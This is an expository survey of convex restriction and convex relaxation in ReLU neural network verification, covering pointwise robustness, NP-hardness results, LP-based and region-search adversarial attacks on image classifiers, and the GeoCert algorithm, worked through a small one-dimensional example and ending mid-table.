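# Convex restriction and convex relaxation in neural network verification

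## Neural network verification and two ways to simplify it

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about everything a trained network will do on a given set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing only samples that set. Researchers have most often studied robustness, which means that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. Proving or refuting robustness requires searching for an input that violates it, but the shape of the set of such inputs makes efficient search impossible in general. Convex restriction and convex relaxation simplify the search by replacing this set with a convex one, which is easier to search. A restriction searches a convex part of the set, so any input it finds is a real violation, though one closer to the original input may lie outside that part. A relaxation searches a convex set that contains the original set, so finding nothing proves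 robustness, though an input it finds may be a false alarm.

### Networks, adversarial examples and pointwise robustness

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and passes every result z through an activation function. The networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). A ReLU is on when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and off when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Since a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear. Its inputs divide into linear regions. Within each region, every ReLU stays on or stays off, so the scores are linear functions of the input.

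Networks that do well on test data can still fail on inputs very close to ones they get right. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows an image that a network classifies as an automobile and a near-copy that it classifies as a truck, although no pixel value differs by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a near-copy is called an adversarial example. In verification, it is a counterexample, an allowed input on which the network violates the property.

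How close the nearest one lies is a natural measure of robustness. Write x₀ for the starting input and measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm). Bastani and colleagues call a network f robust at x₀ for radius ε if every input within distance ε of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. The pointwise robustness is then

ρ(f, x₀) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x₀ for radius ε }.

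This number depends only on the network and the input. That made it attractive in 2016, when researchers commonly trained a network against one attack and then judged its robustness by running the same attack again. A network can learn to resist a particular attack while its nearest counterexample remains just as close to the input.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Computing ρ is an optimisation problem: minimise the distance from x₀ over all inputs that get a wrong label. Bastani and colleagues write the condition "the network gives label ℓ" as a system of constraints, with a separate variable for every internal value. Weighted sums become linear equations. The condition that ℓ wins becomes a linear inequality for each rival label. The distance condition is linear as well, because a largest change of at most ε just means that each coordinate moves by between −ε and ε. The ReLU is the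 exception. With input z and output a, it becomes

(z ≤ 0 AND a = 0) OR (z ≥ 0 AND a = z).

The feasible set is the set of all points that satisfy the constraints. Here, those points are the inputs and internal values that are consistent with both the network and a wrong answer. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Linear equations and inequalities define convex sets. Combining constraints with AND gives the intersection of their sets, and an intersection of convex sets is convex. Combining them with OR gives the union, which may not be convex. For example, the pairs (z, a) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy the ReLU constraint above, one with the ReLU off and the other with it on. Their midpoint, (0, 1), does not satisfy it, because a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0.

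Without the ORs, the problem would be a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The ℓ∞ distance fits this form, and solvers handle LPs in polynomial time. When a linear function is minimised over a convex set, a point that no small move improves is the best point overall, whereas a non-convex set may contain a better one elsewhere.

A network small enough to solve by hand makes this concrete. It has one input x, three ReLUs and two labels, and its margin (the score of the right label minus the score of the other) is

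m(x) = 13 − ReLU(x + 10) − 4·ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 2).

The starting input is x = 0, where m = 13 − 10 = 3. The label changes when m(x) ≤ 0.

For x ≥ −1, only the ReLU with input x + 10 is on, so the margin is m = 13 − (x + 10) = 3 − x. Between −2 and −1, the ReLU with input −x − 1 is also on and adds −4(−x − 1) = 4x + 4, so m = 7 + 3x. Between −10 and −2, the remaining ReLU adds −x − 2, so m = 5 + 2x. Below −10, the ReLU with input x + 10 is off, so m = 15 + 3x.

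| Inputs | ReLU(x + 10) | ReLU(−x − 1) | ReLU(−x − 2) | Margin | Nearest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ −1 | on | off | off | 3 − x | x = 3 |
| −2 ≤ x ≤ −1 | on | on | off | 7 + 3x | none |
| −10 ≤ x ≤ −2 | on | on | on | 5 + 2x | x = −2.5 |
| x ≤ −10 | off | on | on | 15 + 3x | x = −10 |

The network therefore errs exactly when x ≤ −2.5 or x ≥ 3, and ρ = 2.5. The inputs with wrong answers form two separate pieces, one on each side of the starting input, so the set of these inputs is not convex. The nearest counterexample also lies beyond a region, from −2 to −1, that contains no counterexample.

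### What a gradient attack finds

The cheapest way to look for a counterexample ignores the constraint system and follows the slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard attack of this kind after Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their account of robustness around it. PGD starts somewhere in the allowed ball of radius ε around x₀ and repeats one update:

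x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇J(x)) ).

Here J is a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, α is a step size, and Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

If PGD is run on the example with ε = 2.7 and small steps, the ball contains counterexamples between −2.7 and −2.5, but PGD can miss them. Starting from x = 0, it moves right because the margin falls as x grows, and it stops at the edge, x = 2.7, where the margin is 0.3 and the label is still correct. PGD reaches the counterexamples only if it starts to the left of −1, where the margin peaks. Such starts make up 1.7/5.4 of the ball, or about 31%, so ten random starts would all miss with a probability of about 2%.

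Random restarts therefore help a lot in one dimension. In experiments on image classifiers, Madry and colleagues used 100,000 starting points per example. When PGD succeeds, the distance to the point it finds is an upper bound on ρ, but no number of failed runs proves any bound on ρ.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

The table above is an example of an exact method. Fixing the state of every ReLU reduces each OR to one of its two branches, which leaves an LP. The method solves one LP for every pattern of states and takes the smallest distance. However, the number of possible patterns doubles with each added ReLU. Three ReLUs allow eight, of which four occur in the example. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. It reports that naive case-splitting runs into this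 exponential growth in practice as well as in theory, so the approach works only for very small networks.

Cleverer methods can usually avoid most of the patterns, but probably no method always can. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every network.

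Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables or negated variables. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and obtain a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

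which is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. Add up the results for all n clauses and require the total to be n. An input that meets this requirement is a solution to the puzzle, so a fast verifier would be a fast puzzle solver.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired two gaps in the original argument. First, Katz and colleagues meant to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1 by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring a result between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which passes. (Requiring the result to equal ε does work, since only x = 0 and x = 1 achieve it.) Second, membership in NP requires every "yes" answer to have a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the input itself but did not show that it can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off states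 of the ReLUs, since an LP can check the rest once those are fixed.

That repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU states, and that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs. Few other restrictions make it easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output.

A counterexample to robustness is easy to check by running the network on it. Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists. Because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness unless NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

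Even approximating the distance from an input to its nearest counterexample can be hard. A certified lower bound is a radius r within which a method proves that no counterexample exists. If the true distance is r₀, the approximation ratio is r₀/r. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n on networks with n neurons when distance is measured in the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

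The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Theorists already knew that no fast algorithm for this problem guarantees a ratio below about ln n. In the simplest version of the construction, each set is represented by an input that is 0 or 1, and each element by a hidden unit that outputs 1 when the input for at least one set containing it is 1. The network's output is positive only when every element is covered, so the ℓ₁ distance from the all-zeros input to the nearest counterexample is the size of the smallest cover.

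Weng and colleagues also note that dividing an upper bound by its guaranteed ratio gives a lower bound with the same ratio, so the theorem limits fast methods for computing either bound. It does not carry over directly to the ℓ∞ distance used for ρ here, because under ℓ∞ switching on every set moves the input no farther than switching on one. It is also a result about worst-case networks. On small networks where Weng and colleagues could compute the exact distance, their lower bounds were smaller than it by a factor of two to three.

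Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also showed that a low input dimension is of limited help, because under standard assumptions no algorithm can confine the combinatorial explosion to a factor that depends only on the dimension. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that a little noise in the parameters does not remove the hardness either. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Soltanalian adds independent clipped Gaussian noise to every parameter and shows that exact verification still has no complete algorithm that is polynomial in this smoothed sense, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently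 solve every problem in NP.

### Restriction and relaxation

When the exact problem is too hard to solve, one can solve a different problem whose answer gives some information about the original. Optimisation theory had two general methods for doing this, restriction and relaxation, long before anyone verified a neural network. Geoffrion (1969) described them as complementary strategies for large problems in a RAND Corporation report, *Elements of Large-Scale Mathematical Programming*. The journal version, *Elements of Large-Scale Mathematical Programming Part I*, followed in 1970.

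Geoffrion's Restriction adds constraints, typically by fixing most of the variables at zero, and solves the smaller problem. If the solution is not optimal for the original problem, the method releases some variables and tries again. Relaxation ignores some of the constraints and solves the problem without them. If the solution violates any of the ignored constraints, the method puts violated ones back and solves again. Both methods end with an exact solution. Geoffrion's problems were convex from the start, and he used both methods to make them smaller.

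In verification, the purpose of both methods is to make the problem convex. A convex restriction replaces the feasible set F with a convex subset S, and a convex relaxation replaces it with a convex set T that contains F. Bastani and colleagues, who brought the term "convex restriction" into this setting, obtained S by keeping only the branch of each OR that x₀ satisfies. A relaxation replaces each OR with looser linear constraints that both branches satisfy. Researchers who use either strategy on its own often stop after one round rather than iterating to remove the error, so the direction of the error matters.

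Let d be the distance from x₀, so that ρ is the minimum of d over F. Two lines settle the direction:

- S ⊆ F, so every point available in S is also available in F, and min over S of d ≥ ρ.
- F ⊆ T, so every point available in F is also available in T, and min over T of d ≤ ρ.

A restriction gives an upper bound on ρ and can make a network look more robust than it is, while a relaxation gives a lower bound and can make it look less robust. Convexity is needed only to make the two minimisations computationally tractable, and the bounds hold without it.

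Sometimes the simplified problem has no solution. By convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the inequalities still hold. If S is empty, the upper bound on ρ is infinity, which is uninformative. In the example, restricting the search to inputs between −2 and −1 gives an infeasible problem because the margin there never drops below 1, yet there is a counterexample at −2.5. Katz and colleagues make the same point about a shortcut for their solver. When the input of a ReLU can fall only very slightly below zero, the solver can exclude the negative values and treat the ReLU as always on. Any solution found this way also solves the original problem, but the original problem may still have a solution if none is found.

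If T is empty, the lower bound is infinity. F lies inside T, so F is empty too, and there is no counterexample. Geoffrion's procedure stops when a relaxed problem is infeasible, because the original problem must then be infeasible too. In robustness verification, this is the desired outcome because it proves robustness.

If the relaxed problem has a solution, the network may still have no counterexample, because the solution may combine an input with internal values that the network never produces on that input. One can check by running the real network on the input. If its answer is wrong, the input is a real counterexample. If its answer is right, it remains unknown whether a counterexample exists.

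Applying relaxation directly to ρ can give a lower bound of 0. In the example, wrong answers lie on both sides of the starting input, so any convex set that contains them all also contains a point whose input is x = 0. Verifiers therefore usually fix a radius ε and check whether a counterexample exists within it. For ε below 2.5, the example's true feasible set is empty, and a tight enough relaxation is empty too. Repeating the check for different radii approaches ρ from below, and the largest radius that yields a proof is a certified lower bound.

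An exact solver can bound ρ from above and below in the same way. At one test input of a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample within radius 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in 609 seconds that none exists within 0.025. For that input, ρ therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

### What "sound" and "complete" mean

Authors use "sound" and "complete" in different ways, which causes confusion. Most call a verifier sound if every property it reports as proved does hold, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. By these definitions, a relaxation is sound but incomplete. *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026), which studies how far relaxed outputs can stray from true ones, calls it "complete, but unsound".

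The mathematics is the same in both cases, but negating the claim swaps the words "sound" and "complete". Papamichail and colleagues apply them to the set of input-output pairs that a constraint system allows. The system is complete if it allows every pair that the network produces, and sound if it allows no others. A relaxation allows all the true pairs and some false ones. Suppose that for the example at x = 0, where the true margin is 3, some relaxation allows any margin from 1 to 5. If we use it to claim that a margin can occur, it is complete because it includes 3, but unsound because it also includes margins that cannot occur at x = 0, such as 1. If we use it to claim that a margin cannot occur, it is sound because every margin it rules out, such as 0, is impossible, but incomplete because it fails to rule out 1.

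Papamichail and colleagues overstate the danger when they write that an unsound system leads to the verification of queries that fail for the true network. This is right for queries about whether an output is reachable. But they also write a query as a universal statement, that every output reachable from the permitted inputs meets the requirement, and allowing extra outputs can only make such a statement harder to verify. Their discussion of robustness is consistent with this, since the exact encoding also certifies any neighbourhood that the relaxation certifies as robust.

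Katz and colleagues use "sound" for both verdicts, so their solver must be right whether it reports a solution or reports that none exists. Naming the claim each time avoids misunderstanding. A relaxation is sound for "property proved", and a restriction is sound for "counterexample found". A restriction is incomplete because it can miss counterexamples outside the part it searches, so finding none supports neither claim.

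## Searching one linear region, then many (2016–2019)

Inside a linear region, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the inputs in that region that get a particular wrong label form a convex set. Bastani and colleagues searched only the region that contains the starting input. Their method is fast, but it can miss closer counterexamples in other regions. Later researchers searched more regions, at first choosing them at random and later visiting them in an order that ends with the exact answer.

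### One run of the network and one linear program

The algorithm takes a network and a starting input x₀ and has four steps:

1. Run the network on x₀ and record the input z of every ReLU.
2. For every ReLU, keep the half of its OR that x₀ satisfies. If the recorded z is zero or negative, keep (z ≤ 0 AND a = 0). If it is positive, keep (z ≥ 0 AND a = z).
3. Take the label with the second-highest score at x₀ and require it to win.
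4. Minimise the ℓ∞ distance from x₀ under these constraints.

No ORs remain, so the last step is an LP. The conditions on z confine its solution to the linear region of x₀.

In the example network, the three ReLUs receive 10, −1 and −2 at x = 0. The algorithm therefore requires x + 10 ≥ 0, −x − 1 ≤ 0 and −x − 2 ≤ 0, which reduce to x ≥ −1. The margin in this region is 3 − x, so the LP returns x = 3 and a distance of 3.0. The true ρ is 2.5, because a closer counterexample lies at x = −2.5, two regions away.

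The original paper by Bastani and colleagues misprints the ReLU rule. The displayed formula pairs z ≤ 0 with a = z, and z ≥ 0 with a = 0. A conference reviewer noticed that the cases were switched, but the published version still has the mistake. If someone implements the formula as printed, the LP no longer describes the network, and its solutions need not be counterexamples. For example, z = −2 and a = −2 would satisfy the formula, although a real ReLU outputs 0 there. The surrounding text gives the right rule, which is to keep whichever half x₀ satisfies, so this looks like a typesetting error and not a flaw in the method.

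The choice of label in step 3 is a second restriction. The condition "some wrong label wins" is itself an OR, with one branch per wrong label. Solving one LP for each wrong label and keeping the smallest distance would give the nearest counterexample in the region. To save time, Bastani and colleagues solved only the LP for the runner-up, which is not always the label that can overtake the right one at the smallest distance. Suppose the runner-up trails the right label by 1 point and can gain at most 0.1 points per unit of distance, while a third label trails by 2 points and can gain 1 point per unit. The third label can catch up at distance 2, but the runner-up needs a distance of 10. The example network has only two labels, so this restriction has no effect there.

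A large network contributes one sign condition per ReLU, and most of them have no effect on the answer. In a small illustration with eight hidden units, Bastani and colleagues found that six of the conditions held throughout the region. Their solver therefore applies Geoffrion's Relaxation inside the restriction, starting with the equations alone and adding whichever inequalities each solution violates. In the three-ReLU example, once the LP includes the distance and the requirement m ≤ 0, its solution is x = 3, which meets all three sign conditions, so the solver never adds them.

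Lazy constraints cut the time for one input on LeNet, a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. These times imply a speedup of at least 80 times, although the paper describes it as an order of magnitude.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

To describe a whole network, Bastani and colleagues summarised ρ over many inputs with two statistics. Both use a threshold ε and disregard counterexamples farther away than that. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input from the data distribution has a counterexample within ε:

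φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ].

The adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest counterexample among those inputs:

μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ].

A smaller μ is worse because the counterexamples are closer to the inputs. Bastani and colleagues estimated the two statistics by computing the share and the average over a test set, using the LP's result, ρ̂, in place of ρ.

The LP can only overstate the distance ρ, so the frequency it gives is never higher than the true share of these test inputs with ρ ≤ ε. Every input with ρ̂ ≤ ε also has ρ ≤ ε, because ρ ≤ ρ̂, but some inputs with ρ ≤ ε have ρ̂ > ε and are not counted. Any attack that reports only real counterexamples also gives a lower bound on the frequency. When two such attacks give different frequencies for the same network and inputs, the higher one is closer to the true value.

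Severity has no such ordering, because errors in the distances can make the estimate too high or too low. With ε = 20 and two inputs whose true distances are 4 and 18, the true severity is 11. If an attack finds distances of 10 and 18, the estimate is 14. If it finds 4 and 25, the second input drops out of the average because 25 exceeds ε, and the estimate is 4.

A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues raised a related problem: because severity averages only over the inputs that fail, a more robust network can get a worse score. If retraining raises the true distance of 18 to 25 and leaves the other at 4, the network becomes more robust, yet its severity falls from 11 to 4. The reviewer suggested averaging ρ over all inputs and counting it as zero when it exceeds ε, but that average also falls, from 11 to 2. Averaging min(ρ, ε) would work better. With ε = 20, this average rises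 from 11 to 12, and it never falls when a distance grows. Distances found by an attack can make it too high but never too low.

### LeNet, fine-tuning and overfitting to one attack

Bastani and colleagues compared the LP with an earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a loss. Both methods targeted the runner-up label and took about the same time. With ε = 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, L-BFGS found counterexamples for 132 of the 10,000 test digits (1.32%) and the LP for 715 (7.15%). A single step of size 20 along the sign of the gradient found a counterexample for one digit.

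They then fine-tuned LeNet on counterexamples from each method. In each round, they computed counterexamples for the training images, added them to the training set and continued training at a reduced learning rate.

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by LP | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
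| Tuned on L-BFGS, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Tuned on L-BFGS, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned on LP, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Tuned on LP, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Two rounds of tuning on L-BFGS cut the frequency measured with L-BFGS by a quarter, but cut the frequency measured with the LP by only 2.5%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to one attack. Tuning on the LP cut the LP frequency by 30% and the L-BFGS frequency by 15%, so the improvement from LP tuning was apparently more general.

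The conclusion about L-BFGS is solid, since anyone who judged the tuned network by L-BFGS alone would have put its frequency at 0.99%, when it was at least 6.97%. The comparison between the two tuned networks is weaker, because the gain that carried over from the LP to L-BFGS was 20 images (from 132 to 112), and the gain that supposedly failed to carry over in the other direction was 18 (from 715 to 697). A reviewer of Bastani and colleagues also objected that they, too, were measuring robustness with the algorithm they had trained against. The ordering of the estimates does not answer this objection, because each estimate is only a lower bound, and the true frequency behind the 5.03% figure could be above 6.97%.

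The tuned networks also differed in the margin of error required of their training counterexamples. MNIST pixels are whole numbers, and when a counterexample was rounded to whole numbers, it was often no longer misclassified. For fine-tuning, Bastani and colleagues therefore required the wrong label to score higher than the correct one by a margin of 3.0 for the LP and 0.15 for L-BFGS. With a larger margin, L-BFGS found far fewer counterexamples, and with a smaller one, the tuning helped less. Rounding still eliminated 8.3% of the counterexamples on the training set. Some of the difference between the two networks may therefore come from the margins rather than the search methods.

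It is unclear from the paper whether the margins also applied to the frequencies in the table. A margin shrinks the feasible set, so it can only lower the measured frequency. If both margins applied, the LP found five times as many counterexamples under a much stricter requirement. If neither did, the comparison is fair, though some of the 715 counterexamples might no longer be counterexamples after rounding. They would still count towards ρ, which allows any real-valued input. The comparison would unfairly favour the LP only if L-BFGS alone had to meet a margin.

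Bastani and colleagues also tested a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each input took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The network classified 91.31% of the test images correctly, but the LP found counterexamples within a distance of 20 for 61.5% of them, at an average distance (the severity) of only 2.82. One round of fine-tuning barely helped, lowering the frequency to 59.6% and raising the severity to 3.88 while accuracy fell to 90.35%. A severity of 3.88 "pixels" means that every pixel value may change by about four levels out of 255, but one reviewer took it to mean that an attacker had to change about four pixels.

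The other 38.5% of the photographs are not necessarily robust. The LP found no point with the runner-up label within a distance of 20 in their starting regions, but it did not cover other regions or the other eight wrong labels.

### Counterexamples outside the region

Reviewers of Bastani and colleagues' paper mainly objected that closer counterexamples may lie outside the region. Bastani and colleagues had argued for staying inside it on the grounds that adversarial examples exist because networks behave linearly, and so are most likely to occur where the network is exactly linear. One reviewer answered that attacks also succeed well outside the region, since an adversarial change can be multiplied by a fairly large constant and the network still errs. Another pointed out that a network may be approximately linear over a much larger area than the region where it is exactly linear. The region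 ends where a ReLU switches on, even if that hardly changes the scores.

Another reviewer asked whether always keeping the half that x₀ satisfies biases the estimate, and whether choosing halves at random would help. Choosing at random separately for each ReLU would mostly waste effort, because many patterns match no input, like four of the eight in the example. Later attacks avoided this by picking a random input and keeping the halves it satisfies.

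The reviews also show that the idea was unfamiliar. One reviewer described the method as a convex relaxation that gives an upper bound. It does give an upper bound, but it is a convex restriction. Another reviewer could not tell whether dropping half of each OR was an approximation or an exact reformulation. It is an approximation. In slides from 2018, Bastani and colleagues wrote that exact measurement "did not scale", so they offered "useful approximations".

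### Searching many regions at random

The same convex problem can be set up around any point y, so the search can extend from one region to many. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) run the network on y, fix each ReLU in the state it takes there, and search the resulting region for the counterexample nearest to x₀. They measure distance in the ℓ₂ norm (straight-line distance), so the LP becomes a convex quadratic program. Solving it for every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many regions.

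Croce and Hein explain why a search can't simply find one counterexample and then follow the decision boundary into the neighbouring region. The best point in a region usually lies at a corner where several of its faces meet, and the number of regions that touch this corner grows roughly exponentially with the number of faces that meet there.

The attack instead samples linear regions. It first solves the problem in the region containing x₀, as Bastani and colleagues did, and compares the result with a counterexample from DeepFool, a fast attack. It then alternates between two steps. The exploration step draws points around ten stored counterexamples, which may be up to 1.5 times as far from x₀ as the best one. The local step draws points around only the best one. With the paper's settings, the attack examines at most about 1,500 regions per image.

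Croce and Hein could compare their attack's results with the exact optimum on two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. The attack found the optimum for all 50 test images, averaging at most about two seconds per image, while their own implementation of an exact solver needed more than 1,000 seconds. The attack of Carlini and Wagner, then widely considered the strongest, returned distances that were 3% and 7% too long on average and 45% too long at worst. L-BFGS, the baseline from 2016, returned distances that were 27% too long on average on the smaller network and more than twice too long at worst.

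No exact answers were available for the 18 larger networks, which had up to 10,240 hidden units. The distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack were 1.3% to 9.0% longer on average for 16 of these networks and slightly shorter for the other two. On one of those two, the attack found no counterexample for 61 of 500 images.

Success on 50 images does not guarantee success in general, and the search fails on the one-dimensional example. Searching the region of x = 0 yields the counterexample at 3, and DeepFool moves toward the same point. The attack then samples within a distance of 3 around that point, which covers inputs from 0 to 6. These all lie in the region it has already searched, so it never reaches the closer counterexample at −2.5. Images have thousands of dimensions, which give the attack many more paths to a closer counterexample, but it can still settle on a farther one.

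*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) changed the starting points. Its attack takes training images with other labels, moves from each in a straight line towards x₀ until the label is about to change, and searches from there. In the example, a training point at −5 would lead directly to −2.5.

The new solver was also about a thousand times faster. Writing down the constraints of one region takes memory proportional to the number of neurons times the number of input coordinates, which is too much for a large network. The new solver only needs to multiply the constraint matrix by vectors, which it can do without storing it, by passing values forwards and backwards through the network on a graphics processor. It also works on the dual problem, whose value never exceeds the true minimum for the region.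 Once the dual value passes the best distance so far, the region cannot contain anything closer, so the solver goes to the next region. The largest network it was applied to had over 2.8 million neurons.

Croce and colleagues' most striking result was for an MNIST network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. They measured its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample within ε. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss counterexamples. At an ℓ₂ distance of 2.0, the measured figure was 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 random restarts, 64.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 3.2% under the region search. The network therefore had almost no robustness to ℓ₂ changes of this size, although it looked fairly robust under the two established attacks.

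That gap was exceptional. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly better on average than the region search. On the two largest networks, PGD and the region search never differed by more than three percentage points on a sample of 100 images. The region search was the most dependable attack. Across the main experiments it was never more than 5.0 points behind the best attack, while every other attack was at least 50.4 points behind in at least one experiment. But it was slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 18 for PGD, although PGD needs a new run for every value of ε.

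### When one region is enough

All these searches bound ρ from above. A single region can also bound it from below, as Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, showed by comparing two distances. The first, d_B, is the distance from x₀ to the edge of its region. The second, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary of the linear function that the network computes there, extended beyond the region if necessary:

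d_B = min over ReLUs j of |z_j| / ‖v_j‖

d_D = min over wrong labels s of (score of the right label − score of s) / ‖w_s‖

Here z_j is the input of ReLU j at x₀, v_j contains the slopes of that input with respect to the coordinates of x, and w_s contains the slopes of the score difference. For ℓ∞ distance, ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values, because moving every coordinate by t changes a linear function by at most t times that sum. No LP is necessary. The theorem has two cases:

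- If d_D ≤ d_B, then ρ = d_D.
- If d_B ≤ d_D, then ρ ≥ d_B.

This holds because no ReLU switches closer to the input than d_B, so the network agrees with its linear function there. The linear function's label does not change closer than d_D. If d_D ≤ d_B, the linear function's nearest decision boundary point lies within the region, so it is also the network's nearest decision boundary point. If d_D > d_B, the ball of radius d_B around the input contains no counterexamples.

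For the example at x = 0, the ReLUs give distances of 10, 1 and 2, so d_B = 1. The margin is 3 and has a slope of −1, so d_D = 3. The theorem then gives ρ ≥ 1. The margin reaches zero at x = 3, which lies in the region, so this point is a real counterexample and ρ ≤ 3.

The distance d_D is not always an upper bound on ρ. At x = −1.5, for example, the margin is 2.5 and the slope is 3, so d_D = 0.83, which puts the decision boundary at x = −2.33. But the region ends at −2, and the real margin at −2.33 is still positive. The nearest counterexample is at −2.5, a distance of 1.0, so d_D is smaller than ρ. When d_D exceeds d_B, one has to check that the boundary point it gives lies inside the region before treating d_D as an upper bound.

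With ordinary training, the exact case is very rare. Croce and colleagues obtained it for at most 1.12% of test images on any of nine networks, and for at most 0.02% on MNIST. This is consistent with the 2016 results, in which the LP found counterexamples inside the starting region for hundreds of digits, because a region can be thin in one direction and long in others. The distance d_B is measured to the region's nearest boundary, while an LP can search along its length.

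Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks to have wider regions, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D counts as negative when the network misclassifies the input. On German traffic signs, the exact case then covered 99.97% of test images for a network with one hidden layer, and the test error fell from 12.27% to 11.15%. On pictures of clothing it covered 11.22%, and on MNIST only 0.20%. On convolutional networks it covered almost nothing. Wider regions also leave fewer unstable neurons, which makes exact solvers faster.

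The traffic-sign network had 12,596 images with a known optimum against which to test attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack overstated the distance by at least 10% for 18.5% of these images and by at least 20% for 9.1%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, and the region method took 1,701.

d_B is a weak lower bound for other networks. On one MNIST network with wider regions, its average was 0.22 in the ℓ₂ norm, while a convex relaxation method certified 0.69. Croce and colleagues raised the 0.22 to 0.29 by crossing the nearest face of the region, searching the region behind it, and repeating this for up to five neighbours.

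### Expanding until the answer is exact

Without the limit of five, this procedure can run until it finds ρ. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) developed it into an algorithm called GeoCert. GeoCert keeps a list of faces of the regions it has searched, sorted by distance from x₀, and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If that face leads into a new region, GeoCert adds the new region's faces to the list. If the label changes on that face, the face's distance from x₀ is ρ and the search ends.

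The method is correct because any straight path from x₀ to a counterexample must cross a face on the list. The distance from x₀ to the nearest of these faces is therefore always a lower bound on ρ, and it never falls as the search continues. Stopping GeoCert at any point still gives a certified lower bound.

This is practical only if the regions fit together well. Jordan and colleagues prove that the linear regions of a ReLU network meet only along whole shared faces, so each face borders at most two regions, and crossing it almost always switches exactly one ReLU. By contrast, the boundary of a union of k arbitrary overlapping polytopes in n dimensions can break into a number of convex pieces that grows like kⁿ⁻¹.

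GeoCert can also use the margin to order its search. If the margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance, a point with margin m is at least m/L away from any counterexample. Adding m/L to the distance to a face therefore gives a better lower bound on the length of any path through that face to a counterexample. In the example, the steepest slope is 3, so L = 3.

| Face | What lies there | Distance from x = 0 | Margin | Distance + margin/3 |
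|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | next region | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |
| x = −2 | next region | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |
| x = −2.5 | label changes | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| x = 3 | label changes | 3 | 0 | 3 |

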